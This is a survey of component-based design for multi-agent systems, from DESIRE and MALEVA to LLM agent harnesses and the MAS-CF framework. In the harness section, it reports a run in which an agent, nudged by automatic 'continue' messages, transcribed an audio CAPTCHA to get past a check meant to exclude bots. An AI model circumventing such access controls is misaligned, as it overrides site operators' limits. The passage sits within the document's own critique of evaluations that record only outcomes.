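# Component-based design of reliable multi-agent systems: how agents are divided, connected and verified

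## Agents, components and reliability

Component-based design is a way of building multi-agent systems from autonomous programs, called agents, and the smaller parts inside them, all with declared boundaries. Engineers who use it hope to replace one part without rewriting the others, and to use what they know about each part to argue that the whole system behaves properly. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the approach in the 1990s and took much of it from conventional software engineering. It matters again because many agents now run on large language models, whose behaviour nobody can specify in the way the older methods require.

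### Two agents and a cylinder

Engelfriet, Jonker and Treur, in *Compositional Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Temporal Multi-Epistemic Logic*, use an example that can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Two programs, A and B, must classify an object. A can observe it only from below and sees a circle, and B can observe it only from the side and sees a square. Neither view is enough to classify the object, but once A receives B's result, it can apply the rule that a circle from below and a square from the side mean the object is a cylinder.

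A and B are agents. An agent is a program that pursues goals, has its own thread of control and can refuse a request. Haendchen Filho, Caminada and colleagues note in *Facilitating the Specification Capture and Transformation Process* that definitions vary widely, but they treat the last two properties, which they call autonomy, as among the central features. An ordinary function, by contrast, runs whenever another program calls it. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact through messages or a shared environment. A and B interact in both ways, since they exchange messages and look at the same object, which Engelfriet and colleagues model as a separate part, the external world.

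How much initiative each agent takes is up to the designer. A pro-active agent observes, communicates and draws conclusions unprompted, while a reactive one waits for a request. Two agents with three such activities each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and Engelfriet and colleagues report a verification of every one. (If both agents are reactive in everything and nobody outside prompts them, each waits for the other and no answer ever comes.)

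A component is a replaceable unit of software that other software uses only through its declared interfaces, which list what may pass in or out. Agent A is a component because the rest of the system interacts with it only through its inputs (observation results, messages from B) and its outputs (requests to observe, messages to B, conclusions). Inside A, one component handles interaction with the world, another handles interaction with other agents, a third controls the agent's own process, and a fourth holds the classification rules. The component with the rules is primitive, meaning that it contains no other components, while A and the system as a whole are composed.

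When agent A sends a message to agent B, the link between them renames it from "to be communicated to B" to "communicated by A". Each component can therefore keep its own vocabulary, and a change in A's terms requires a change to the link but not to B.

Engineers also distinguish a component's provided interface, which is what it offers to others, from its required interface, which is what it needs from them. B provides a side view on request, and A requires one. These interfaces don't specify whether the side view will be accurate, so engineers add a contract, which states what a component may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. Haendchen Filho and colleagues describe it as a specification that "mutually binds the client and the providers" of an interface. For example, A's contract could be that if observations are correct and B answers every request truthfully,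 A will eventually output the right type of object.

Even this modest contract relies on an assumption. A plug can have a circular base but look square from the front and triangular from the side. If B stood in front of one, A would call it a cylinder, so the classification rule is correct only if there are no such plugs.

A component model is a set of rules that define what counts as a component and how components connect. In the example, every component has an input and an output interface, and links carry statements from the output of one to the input of another. A component framework is running software that developers plug components into and that controls how they interact. Briot (2005), in seminar slides on agents and components, traced the idea of software components to integrated circuits. The same analogy can be extended to compare the model to the standard for pins and voltages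 and the framework to the powered board with its sockets.

### Inside an agent and between agents

In *DESIRE*, Brazier, Dunin-Keplicz and colleagues separate two levels of design: intra-agent functionality, the expertise an agent needs for its own tasks, and inter-agent functionality, what it needs to coordinate and cooperate with others. They illustrate their modelling framework, also called DESIRE (for "DEsign and Specification of Interacting REasoning components"), with a system of seven agents that ran in a control room in the north of Spain and helped to manage an electricity transportation network. They describe four of the agents. One collects alarm messages and takes snapshots of the network. A fast, crude diagnostic agent finds the approximate region of a fault, called the initial blackout area. A slower diagnostic agent lists possible causes and tests each in turn. The fourth plans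 the repair, which a human operator then guides.

The internal design of the slow diagnostic agent specifies how it generates, refines and validates hypotheses. It also includes the components that every agent in the system has for controlling its own process, managing communication and maintaining information about the world. The design of the organisation specifies which agents send what information to which others. The fast agent's model of its acquaintances records that the slow agent is interested in the blackout area, so the fast agent normally sends the area without being asked, though the slow agent can also request it. Once the slow agent has the area, it rejects every hypothesis outside it.

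Whether that pruning is safe depends on both levels. According to Brazier and colleagues, the slow agent's first list and the blackout area both always contain the actual fault, so discarding everything outside their overlap cannot discard the fault. But if the fast agent draws the area too small, the slow agent may discard the true cause even though all its own components work as designed, and inspecting the slow agent would not reveal the error.

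The DESIRE designers first divided the whole task of managing the network into subtasks, then decided which agent or human should perform each one. In principle, a designer can therefore move a subtask from one agent to another and keep its specification. The method also allows subtasks to be assigned at run time.

### Traces, safety and liveness

A claim about what a system does needs something to be a claim about. Engelfriet and colleagues treat time as a row of steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and describe at each step what every component has at its input, inside it and at its output. The sequence that one run produces is a trace. Haendchen Filho and colleagues use sequences of events, such as calls on an interface, where Engelfriet and colleagues use sequences of states; for most purposes either will do. With the work inside each agent squeezed into single steps, one trace of the cylinder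 system could look like this:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A outputs a request to observe the object from below, and a request for B's view |
| 1 | The requests arrive at the external world and at B |
| 2 | The world outputs "circle" for A; B outputs a request to observe the object from the side |
| 3 | "Circle" arrives at A; B's request arrives at the world |
| 4 | The world outputs "square" for B |
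| 5 | "Square" arrives at B |
| 6 | B outputs "square" as a message to A |
| 7 | The message arrives at A |
| 8 | A outputs "cylinder" |

Another run might give a different trace, because the world responds late or B is busy. The system's possible behaviour is the set of all its traces. Brazier, Jonker and Treur define the behaviour of component-based agents this way in *Dynamics and Control in Component-Based Agent Models*.

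A safety property is a claim that something never happens in any trace, such as that the system never outputs "cylinder" for an object that is not one. A liveness property is a claim that something eventually happens in every trace, such as that the system eventually outputs some answer. In the notation of Engelfriet and colleagues, Gφ means that φ holds at all future points and Fφ means that it holds at some future point, so the safety claim has the form G¬(wrong answer) and the liveness claim F(answer).

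Safety and liveness properties differ in practice in the evidence that can refute them. A safety violation happens at a definite step and cannot be undone later, so an observer can detect it from the run so far. No finite part of a run can refute a liveness property, such as a guarantee of an eventual answer, because the answer may still come at the next step. Adding a deadline, such as "an answer within ten steps", turns it into a safety property, because the absence of an answer after ten steps is a violation.

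A useful specification needs both safety and liveness properties, because either kind is easy to satisfy alone. A system that never outputs anything never gives a wrong answer, and a system that immediately outputs "cylinder" for every input always answers.

### What "reliable" can mean

Calling a system reliable can mean different things. In *Verified Systems by Composition from Verified Components*, Xie and Browne base reliability on proof. They specify temporal properties of a component, which are claims about its traces, and verify them by model checking, an automatic search of all reachable states of a model for a violation. They then package the properties with the component, so that a developer choosing a part can consider its proven behavior over time as well as its purpose. The proof covers every trace of the model, but it applies to a run of the software only if the software follows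 the model and the surroundings satisfy the assumptions.

In Mason and Woit's theory, component developers take measurements that system designers later use to calculate the reliability of a system they have neither implemented nor tested. Reliability here is the probability that a component or system meets its contract over a run, which is also what engineers usually mean by the word on its own. Suppose that each agent in the example reads its view correctly in 98 runs out of 100, that the errors are independent and that everything else works. Both readings are then right in 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent, of runs. A proof that A always classifies correctly is still valid, but it assumes correct observations, and that assumption is false in the other 4 per cent of runs. Independence is also a strong assumption, since bad light may spoil both views at once.

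Designing for recovery means assuming that failures will happen and planning how the system continues afterwards. *Dependable Multi-agent Systems* describes a layered reference architecture that assigns each source of failure, and the handling of the resulting error, to a particular layer. In the cylinder system, A could repeat its request whenever B has not answered within ten steps. This would handle a lost message, but not a wrong answer that arrives on time.

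A system may therefore recover from every crash and still misclassify objects, and a system with no proven properties may succeed in 999 runs out of 1,000. A change that supports one claim can also undermine another. Having A repeat its request makes an answer more likely, but it creates new traces, such as those in which B receives the same request twice, and a proof about the original design does not cover them.

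More can go wrong with agents than with ordinary components. In *Designing Reliable Multi-agent Systems*, the abstract of a talk in Edinburgh, Roberston lists some of the causes. Agents may use heuristics, which often work but carry no guarantee. Asynchronous messages can lead to surprising behaviour in the group. Individual agents may breach the conventions of their society, and hazards that one agent could contain may multiply across many. These problems call for different remedies. Heuristics mostly need measurement, while proofs are good at finding the unforeseen sequences of events that message timing can produce. If an outsider wrote the misbehaving agent, the other agents can do little except notice the breach and limit the damage. Roberston argues that engineers have to solve such problems within a single design method.

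### From DESIRE to language models

DESIRE began as a framework for specifying complex reasoning systems. In the mid-1990s Brazier, Dunin Keplicz and colleagues applied it to a real multi-agent system in *Formal Specification of Multi-Agent Systems*. They did so because, as they explained in the paper on the Spanish network, developers were building most agent applications ad hoc, with little specification in advance, and this lack of rigour was holding the technology back. General-purpose specification languages such as Z and VDM already existed, but DESIRE offered more support because it committed the designer to one type of architecture and its tools could generate a working prototype from the specification. The Amsterdam group behind DESIRE also worked out how to prove properties of a system from properties of its components.

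By 2002, the method included reusable models for types of agents, tasks and patterns of reasoning (Brazier, Jonker and Treur, *Principles of Component-Based Design of Intelligent Agents*). But verification of multi-agent systems "hardly occurs in design practice", Brazier, Cornelissen and colleagues wrote in *Compositional Verification of a Multi-Agent System for One-to-Many Negotiation*, partly because the important properties concern the joint behaviour of many agents, which is hard to analyse. Jennings and Bussmann (2003) recommended building complex systems as "interacting, autonomous, flexible components (i.e., as agents)", but conceded that there was no quantitative evidence that agents improved software development. They added that the same was true of rival approaches such as design patterns.

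"A Component-Based Model for Building Reliable Multi-Agent Systems", by Aluizio Haendchen Filho, Arndt von Staa and Carlos José Pereira de Lucena, was on the programme of the 28th Annual IEEE/NASA Software Engineering Workshop, held in Greenbelt, Maryland, in December 2003. The workshop's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *28. SEW 2003*, lists the paper in a session called "Agents and Run-Time Issues", with work on intelligent swarms and the run-time verification of autonomous software. Haendchen Filho and von Staa also helped develop MAS-CF, a component framework for multi-agent systems. In the MAS-CF paper, "reliable" describes program code that a generator produces from stored specifications, which does not quite match any of the claims above.

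Component-based thinking about agents has continued since. *Engineering MAS*, a recent doctoral thesis from the University of São Paulo, bases a framework for multi-agent systems on a pattern called Entity-Component-System and reports small trials with graduate students who were new to agent theory. (In that pattern, familiar from video games, a component is a bundle of data with no behaviour, so the word has a different meaning there.)

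LLM agents raise the question of reliability again. They make decisions using a large language model, a program trained to continue text, and can call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. If a language model replaces the classification component of agent A, the interface can stay the same, taking two views and returning a type of object, but the guarantee does not carry over. An engineer could read the old component's rule and work out which type it would return for a circle and a square. The model has no such rule to read, only a very large number of numerical parameters, and it may give a different answer for the same two views on the next run. Testing can estimate how often the model is right on inputs like those tested, which supports only a claim about probability. Engineers who want to prove something about the whole system must either do so without a guarantee from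 the model or put a provable component, such as a fixed rule that checks each answer, between the model and the rest of the system.

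## How a single agent is divided into components

An engineer can swap a language model into agent A of the cylinder example because the designer made classification a separate component. If the designer had spread the classification rules over several components, the engineer would have no single part to replace. Whether a change stays inside one component depends on how the designer divided the agent, and designers have divided agents in quite different ways.

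### Four places to cut

Briot, Meurisse and Peschanski, in *Architectural Design of Component-based Agents*, sort agent architectures into four styles, which divide an agent by cycle, view, level or behaviour. They focus mainly on what a designer can reuse. One way to compare the styles is to consider how a warehouse delivery robot built in each style would accommodate a better camera and a new rule that it must keep clear of forklifts.

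The cycle-based style divides an agent into the stages of its basic loop, in which it perceives, updates its internal state, forms intentions and acts. In Yoav Shoham's agent-oriented programming architecture, for example, the agent reads incoming messages on each pass, updates its beliefs and commitments, and carries out the commitments that are due. In a robot built this way, a better camera affects only the perception stage, as long as that stage still outputs the same sort of description. Adding a rule to avoid forklifts requires the designer to edit every stage, because the robot has to detect forklifts, remember where they are, form an intention to avoid them and steer away. Changing the order of the stages requires a different architecture.

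The view-based style gives each aspect of the agent's situation its own component. VOLCANO has four components, called bricks, for agent, environment, interaction and organisation. The new camera belongs in the environment brick. The bricks don't fit together directly, so each of the six pairs needs an adaptor. Briot and colleagues point out that anyone who replaces a brick must also rewrite its three adaptors.

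InteRRaP divides an agent by level. *Unifying Control in a Layered Agent* describes it as a world interface, a knowledge base and a control unit with three layers, which handle ready-made behaviours, planning the agent's own actions and planning jointly with others. The forklift rule could go into the lowest layer without changing either planner. However, the knowledge base has corresponding layers, so a new joint planner has to work with the existing model of the other agents or include its own. Briot and colleagues consider general-purpose architectures of this sort powerful but complex.

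Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture for robots makes each whole behaviour a component, such as wandering at random or avoiding obstacles. All the behaviours run at once in a fixed hierarchy, and one behaviour can replace the input of the behaviour below it or suppress its output. When an obstacle is close, avoidance takes over from wandering. In this architecture the forklift rule is a single new component, while the camera may affect every behaviour that uses it. The new component still needs a place in the hierarchy, and because the hierarchy controls the robot, adding the component may disturb the other behaviours.

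Briot and colleagues conclude that most of these architectures are stable and generic but not very flexible. It is often difficult to replace or add a component, and even harder to remove one.

### DESIRE's generic agent model

The generic agent model in DESIRE also divides an agent by view, but the designer specifies the connections instead of programming adaptors. In *Beliefs, Intentions and DESIRE*, Brazier, Dunin-Keplicz and colleagues give every agent the same four top-level components as agent A in the cylinder example, which they call world management, agent management, own process control and agent-specific tasks. World management also maintains what the agent knows about the world, and agent management maintains what it knows about other agents.

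Ten information links connect the first three components to one another and to the agent's interface. One carries incoming messages to agent management. Another carries any facts about the world from those messages to world management, where they join the facts the agent observed itself. Own process control receives information from both and sends back the observations, actions and messages that the agent has committed to. The generic model has no links for the specific task, because different tasks need different information.

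Links determine what can flow between components, and task control determines when each component works. At the top level, every generic component and link becomes "awake" at the start, which means that it processes new information as soon as it arrives. Order can matter at lower levels. Brazier and colleagues divide the own process control component into three components that determine beliefs, desires and intentions. Task control activates the belief component first, the desire component once the belief component has drawn every conclusion it can, and then the intention component. The earlier components stay awake afterwards, so if the agent later drops a belief that it took from another agent's message, the retraction travels along the links and can cancel a goal that relied on the belief, and then the plan for that goal.

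Task control treats the components inside as black boxes and uses only information about whether they succeeded or failed. A designer can therefore replace a set of reasoning rules with a neural network or a decision-theoretic calculation without changing the control rules.

In *Structuring Agents for Adaptation*, Van Splunter, Wijngaards and Brazier give an example of replacing a component. They treat the generic model as a frame with seven slots, each with requirements for the component that fills it. The agent in their example rates web pages by counting how often a search term occurs. Its owner wants a better service, with a search that includes synonyms, for sites where she is a preferred client. An automated "agent factory" finds an extended analysis component in a library, fills most of its slots with the old parts, and adds a new part that looks up synonyms. It then puts the result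 into the slot for the agent's specific task, along with a component that chooses the level of service.

The structure clearly limits how much has to change, but the example doesn't cover everything in the request. The agent must also keep a list of the sites that prefer its owner, which seems to belong in the slots that maintain information, but van Splunter and colleagues describe only the changes to the specific task. They also had to replace one step of the agent's working routine, "perform current selected job", with four, because the agent now has to plan each job before doing it.

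### Prey and predator

MALEVA, Briot and colleagues' component model, uses whole behaviours as its components, as Brooks did, but drops his fixed hierarchy. They built it mainly for simulations of animals, people and economies, where researchers often want to try the same behaviours in a different order.

In an ordinary program, a call to a piece of code both passes it data and makes it run. MALEVA separates these by giving each component data ports and control ports. Data ports carry information, and each has a declared type. Control ports carry activation signals. A component runs only when a signal reaches its control input, and when it finishes, it passes the signal on through its control output. In the Java version, data that arrives before the component is activated waits in a queue at the port.

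Suppose component B uses data that component A produces. If the designer connects A's control output to B's control input, B runs after A has finished. If both receive a control signal at the start, they run at the same time and B uses A's results as they appear. The data connection and the code of A and B are the same in both cases.

Briot and colleagues build a prey animal from three components. Flee takes a predator's location and outputs a move away from it. RandomMove needs no data and outputs a random move. Switch only directs control. It has a data input, If, and two control outputs, Then and Else. When Switch receives the activation signal, it checks If for data. If there is any, it sends the signal and the data out through Then. Otherwise, it sends only the signal through Else.

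To assemble the prey, the designer connects the predator sensor to If, Then to Flee, and Else to RandomMove. When a predator comes into view, its location arrives at If, and Switch activates Flee and forwards the location to it. Flee computes a move and sends it to the effector, which changes the animal's position. When no predator is in view, Switch activates RandomMove and the animal wanders. The designer then wraps the three components into one composed component, Prey, with a single data input for a predator's location and a single data output for a move.

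A predator in this simulated world chases prey, flees other predators and otherwise wanders. The Prey component already handles fleeing and wandering, and nothing inside it depends on the kind of animal it steers. The designer therefore puts Prey, unchanged, inside a new component called Predator and adds a behaviour called Follow. Predator runs Follow if the animal senses prey and activates Prey if it doesn't.

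This wiring puts hunger before fear, so a predator that senses both a prey and a rival goes after the prey. Briot and colleagues mention that other combinations are possible, and fear can come first without any new behaviour. In that arrangement, one Switch tests for a rival and, if there is one, activates Prey with the rival's location, so the animal flees. If there isn't, a second Switch tests for prey. If it finds one, it activates Follow. Otherwise it activates Prey with no location, so the animal wanders.

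| The predator senses | Hunger first | Fear first |
|---|---|---|
| A prey | Follow | Follow |
| A prey and a rival | Follow | Flee |
| A rival | Flee | Flee |
| Nothing | RandomMove | RandomMove |

Flee, Follow, RandomMove and Prey are the same in both columns. The priorities here are a few connections that a designer can redraw, whereas in a subsumption robot they are part of the architecture. This matters for simulation because Briot and colleagues note that results can be biased when the actions inside an agent always run in the same order. Researchers who can vary the order on its own can measure its effect on the results.

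The drawback is that the designer has to draw all the connections, and in large applications the diagrams become large too. Briot and colleagues suggest replacing them with a process algebra, a compact notation for activities that run in parallel. In their formula, the predator runs Follow when there is prey, Flee when there is a predator, and RandomMove when either is absent. Taken literally, the formula would make a predator that sees prey but no other predator chase and wander at the same time, which the wired version never does. Model checking could expose such differences, and Briot and colleagues give this kind of analysis as one reason to want a formal notation.

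### Modules made of beliefs, goals and plans

Many agent platforms use the belief-desire-intention model. The agent stores beliefs about its surroundings, has goals (its desires), and keeps a library of plans. When a goal or an event comes up, the agent looks through its library for a plan that fits the situation. An intention is a plan that the agent has committed to carrying out. The mental vocabulary is a design aid, and Brazier and colleagues say that it does not imply that computers really have beliefs.

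An ability such as driving a car needs both beliefs and plans, so a store of beliefs and a library of plans are poor units of reuse. JACK, a commercial Java framework, therefore groups the beliefs and plans for one ability into a module called a capability. *JACK Intelligent Agents*, by Howden, Rönnquist and colleagues, explains that JACK's developer added capabilities after customer projects showed the need for modular development and reuse. Jadex, whose documentation credits JACK with the first implementation (*Chapter 6. Capabilities*), lets capabilities contain other capabilities to any depth.

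Other code cannot call a capability's plans directly, because the agent selects plans as it runs. Nunes argues in *Capability Relationships in BDI Agents* that a capability's interface should therefore consist of goals. Her example is a household robot with capabilities for floor cleaning, laundry and transportation. The cleaning and laundry plans need the robot to move, so they issue the goal move(x, y), which the transportation plans achieve. A developer can rewrite the transportation plans without changing the other two capabilities.

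Beliefs are harder to hide inside a capability because nested capabilities may need to share them. The robot's sweeping and vacuuming capabilities, for example, both need knowledge about the floor that is held by the floor-cleaning capability containing them. Nunes lets inner capabilities read the beliefs of the capability that contains them, and accepts that this ties them more closely together. JACK and Jadex let a capability export its beliefs, but Nunes objects that outside code can then come to depend on how the capability stores its knowledge and break when that changes. Adding a capability can also affect other parts of the agent. If the new capability has a plan for cleaning floors, the agent can choose that plan whenever the floor-cleaning capability issues the goal of cleaning a floor, so the robot may clean differently even though nobody has edited the floor-cleaning capability.

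*Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) presents BOID, an architecture with one component each for an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component takes in logical statements and applies its rules to produce others. Suppose the belief component has the rules "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet". With no input, it outputs "it is raining". A feedback connection returns this statement to the component's input, and on the next pass it also outputs "the streets are wet".

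BOID settles conflicts between components by ranking them. Beliefs come first, which makes the agent realistic. The other three can be ranked in six orders, each giving a different type of agent. For example, an agent might intend to finish a report tonight, have an obligation to visit a relative and desire to see a film. If intentions rank next after beliefs, it finishes the report, and Broersen and colleagues call such an agent stable. An agent is selfish if it ranks desires above obligations, and social if it does the reverse. As with the predator, the designer changes the agent's character by reordering the components without changing their contents.

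### The parts of an LLM agent

The obvious way to divide an LLM agent is into the model and everything else. *Self-Harness* (2026) uses the word "harness" for everything around a fixed model, including the instructions, tools and memory; others call this the "scaffold". In its method, the model running inside the harness also proposes changes to the harness, while the model's own parameters stay the same.

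The instructions are persistent text that describes the agent's role and rules. Memory stores information that must be kept beyond the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, such as past messages, summaries and files. Tools are functions that the model can request by name, each with a description and a list of arguments. A control program connects these parts and runs them in a loop.

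*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures, C, U and T, that run in a loop. C uses the current state of the task to build the context, which is the text the model receives. The model responds with an action, sampled from a probability distribution over possible responses. U carries out the action, collects the result and updates the state. T determines whether to stop or continue. Under this definition, an agent is one model paired with one harness. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) adds verifiers, which check a proposed action before it is carried out.

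Some of these parts have clean interfaces. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes separating the control program from the session, a log of everything that has happened, and from the sandbox, where the agent runs code. At first all three shared one container, and if it failed, the session was lost. Now the control program calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string. If a sandbox fails, the model gets an error message and can ask for a new sandbox. If the control program crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event.

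That makes the parts replaceable as software, but it doesn't make the agent's behaviour divisible in the same way. DESIRE's links specify which component receives which information, and MALEVA's Flee receives only a location. In an LLM agent, the instructions, tool descriptions and history all arrive in a single text, and any part of it can influence any decision. When a developer rewords one tool's description, the input changes even for decisions unrelated to that tool.

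### Why changing one part changes the others

Developers also build assumptions about a particular model into the rest of the agent. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so they had the harness clear the context from time to time. The later Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, so clearing the context became useless.

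The harness also controls what feedback the model gets about its own mistakes. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares Kimi K3's runs on the same image-editing task in two harnesses. In both, the model wrote a command that left the image editor waiting for input forever. The openJiuwen harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out the cause, found that the output image already existed, checked it and passed the task. The PI harness has no default time limit for commands, so the model received nothing further and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output.

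Effects like this can add up to large differences. Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, and two of the models in their makers' own harnesses as well, on three sets of tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. They ran each task only once, so the five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, but the 19-task gap in PI is hard to explain that way. Some settings also differed across harnesses, so the results show that the combination of model and harness matters, but not which part of the harness is responsible.

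Wang and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and found that the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. They also built a harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. Hiding tools behind a search function, meant to save context space, sometimes used more text or reduced accuracy. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested compliance with banking rules. One of its four models was the most compliant when the harness included a reviewer, at 93.6 per cent of cases, and the least compliant when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching, at 82.1 per cent. Another model was hardly affected, and the overall evidence that models respond differently to harnesses fell just short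 of the usual threshold for significance.

Other measurements make the harness look much less important. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32 per cent of the variation in whether a run solves a coding task to the task, 2.7 per cent to the model and only 0.3 per cent to the harness. The harness figure isn't directly comparable with the quarter that Wang and colleagues report, because they averaged over tasks before dividing up the variation, which removes the differences between easy and hard tasks, and they counted the harness's interaction with the model. Even so, the model accounted for about nine times as much variation as the harness in the coding results. The harness did affect how much text a model used. Kimi K3 used twice as much per solved task in one harness as in another. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a fortyfold gap in text per solved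 task across three harnesses and two models, while success rates differed by at most eight percentage points.

Stronger models may depend less on their harness. In figures collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent on software repairs depending on the harness, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. Part of that smaller range may come from the difference between the two Opus models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) also cites an evaluation of 33 harnesses by Ndzomga in which scores shifted but the ranking of models stayed stable. However, Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any of those models, solved almost twice as many of the hard command-line tasks in one harness as in another. Stronger models may tolerate a poor harness on ordinary tasks but not on difficult ones, though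 nobody has tested this directly.

A model's score in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another, and replacing any part is a reason to test the whole agent again. The test also has to examine how the agent reached its result. In one of the tasks that Li and colleagues ran, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to complete the check. Two of them ended the run there, and the agent failed the task. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a message telling the model to continue working. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the check, passed it and finished the task. A test that recorded only the result would have rated openJiuwen the best of the three.

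## How agents are plugged into a shared framework

Designers of multi-agent systems must decide how much each agent will know about the others. In the Spanish electricity network, the fast diagnostic agent relied on its model of what information the slow one needed. Splitting the slow agent into two specialists would probably have required updating that model. In MAS-CF, a Java framework, each agent connects only to the framework and requests services by name, so it need not know which agent supplies them.

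### One request through MAS-CF

MAS-CF has two parts, System and Infrastructure. System has three tiers. Individual agents plug into the multi-agent system (MAS) tier, and whole multi-agent systems plug into the Domain tier, which lets them share services. Infrastructure holds general-purpose components, such as those for database access. These components offer services but never request any, so they have only a provided interface.

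In an example from Haendchen Filho and colleagues, an agent called Advisor provides a service called "Advising Receive" in an academic advisement system. A request for the service enters through DomainIn, the provided interface of the Domain tier. The tier's controller needs to find the provider, so a helper program searches the service catalogue, an XML file (text with labelled fields). Each entry lists the service's name, a description in words, the responsible agent, the agent's location, its system and domain, and the type of protocol it uses. The framework adds these entries when a developer registers an agent.

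The helper program returns its result as text, which the controller uses to create a running instance. Only the controllers deal with the program classes, so the rest of the system does not depend on those classes. In the MAS tier, the generated code first checks that the service name isn't empty and that a list of inputs exists. It then looks up the current state of the request, gets an instance of the agent from the controller, records the next state and runs the agent.

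Every agent has two interfaces, AgentIn and AgentOut. AgentIn looks like this in Java, and AgentOut takes the same parameters:

```
public void AgentIn(String service, Vector in, Vector out)
```

In a real system the agent's own name replaces "Agent", so the Advisor has AdvisorIn and AdvisorOut. Both take the name of a service, a list of inputs and a list for the results. Requests arrive through AdvisorIn, and the developer writes the code that handles them. To get a student's record, the Advisor calls AdvisorOut with the name of a service that supplies records, and the framework finds the provider in the same way as before. The results return through the chain of calls. If the catalogue entry shows that an agent uses another message language, an adapter component translates the messages.

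Haendchen Filho and colleagues also model the architecture as a finite transition system, a set of states with labelled steps between them. Each tier has its own transition system, with states for its interfaces and a nested group of states for the controller and its helpers. The labels show whether a tier emits or absorbs an action. All the tiers run at the same time, and expressions in CCS, Robin Milner's notation for communicating processes, determine how they synchronise. The model's traces are therefore the routes a request can take through the tiers. The model does not cover what an agent does with the request.

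When a developer creates a new system or agent, a generator reads its specification from the XML file and fills in a Java template with one case for each state in the model. The code for the MAS tier is fixed apart from a few names. For an agent, the generator produces a partly finished class, and the developer can write its internals in any style, including the belief-desire-intention style. Haendchen Filho and colleagues use the model to organise this code but do not report using it to prove any properties.

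### What the agents gain and what they still depend on

The Advisor can request a student's record without specifying whether another agent or an infrastructure component should supply it. Developers can also register a new agent, or a new version of an existing one, while the system is running. They don't have to edit the agents that use the service, because the controllers look up providers at run time. Haendchen Filho and colleagues don't discuss what happens to requests that the old version has not finished.

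The Advisor still depends on the name of the service and on an unwritten agreement about the contents of the lists. A Vector accepts objects of any type in any order. For example, the old record service might expect a student number followed by a year, while the new version expects the year first. The compiler accepts both versions, and their catalogue entries can be identical. If the Advisor keeps sending the student number first, the mistake appears only when a request runs, and it may go unnoticed even then because a year could also be a valid student number.

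Haendchen Filho and colleagues chose this type because messages often contain complicated data and because it lets one signature serve every agent. But they also define an agent's contract by its method signatures, which are the same for all agents, so an agent that returns bus timetables would satisfy the Advisor's contract. The contract ensures that any agent can be plugged in, but meeting it is almost no evidence that the agent will do its job.

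Every request also depends on the catalogue and the controllers. The framework works from a copy of the catalogue and restores the copy from the original if it fails, and developers can rebuild the file from the interface specifications. These measures deal with a damaged catalogue but not with an entry that names the wrong agent. In the published fragment of generated code, if the agent cannot be created or run, a routine only shows a message, and no step reports the failure to the requester.

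The evidence that the design works in practice comes from one application, which supported virtual-reality therapy for autistic children and children with a diagnosis of psychosis. Haendchen Filho and colleagues found that the framework made the agents much easier to write, because developers could concentrate on the services. They gave no measurements or comparison with another framework, and expected more concrete results from later applications.

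### Connections that the designer writes down

Other designers wanted the connections between components to be explicit, so they used architecture description languages, which are notations for a system's components and connections. In Wright, a connector is an entity of its own, with a formal description of how each participant must behave, including the order of messages. In Darwin, which is simpler, the designer declares which required service connects to which provided service.

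Haendchen Filho and colleagues cite two objections from Clemens Szyperski, a component software researcher. Components can interact only if somebody has connected them, which makes it harder to add new ones at run time. A connector described in detail can also become so complex that it needs components of its own, and is then hardly different from a component. MAS-CF therefore leaves the connecting to the controllers.

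This choice makes it harder to argue that the whole system is reliable. With declared connections, an engineer can see from the design which components can affect which others, and leave the rest out of a proof. In MAS-CF, any agent may request any service in the catalogue, and the catalogue can change during a run, so a proof about the Advisor would have to cover every provider it might reach, including any not yet written, or assume that each provider meets a contract stronger than the shared signature.

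In JADE, a widely used Java platform for agents, an agent can look up a service in a directory, but it then addresses its messages to the provider it has found. The messages follow the standards of FIPA, a body that defined a common language for agents. Jadex, whose capabilities were described earlier, later introduced "active components", which declare their provided and required services as ordinary Java interfaces with typed methods. The platform can still search for a provider at run time. Agents can therefore use typed messages and still be independent of particular providers, so the untyped lists in MAS-CF are a separate design choice with its own drawback.

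### Transport vehicles without a central server

Danny Weyns and his colleagues at the university in Leuven examined the drawbacks of their agent architecture more closely. Between 2004 and 2007 they worked with Egemin, a company that makes driverless vehicles for warehouses. Egemin's central server controlled all the vehicles with fixed rules, such as where a vehicle should wait after dropping a load at a given place. Customers wanted vehicles that could adapt to the situation and leave or rejoin the system without disrupting it.

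In *Decentralized Control of Automatic Guided Vehicles*, Weyns, Holvoet and colleagues (2008) describe a design with one agent per vehicle and one per load. The agents coordinate mainly through a shared "virtual environment", because direct messages would have put all the complexity of coordination inside the agents. Every vehicle holds a local copy of this environment. Before a vehicle moves, its agent marks the area it will drive through. If two vehicles' marked areas overlap, the local environments use priorities to decide which vehicle goes first. As in MAS-CF, agents don't need to know in advance which others are present. Software called ObjectPlaces tracks the vehicles within collision range and updates the group as they come and go.

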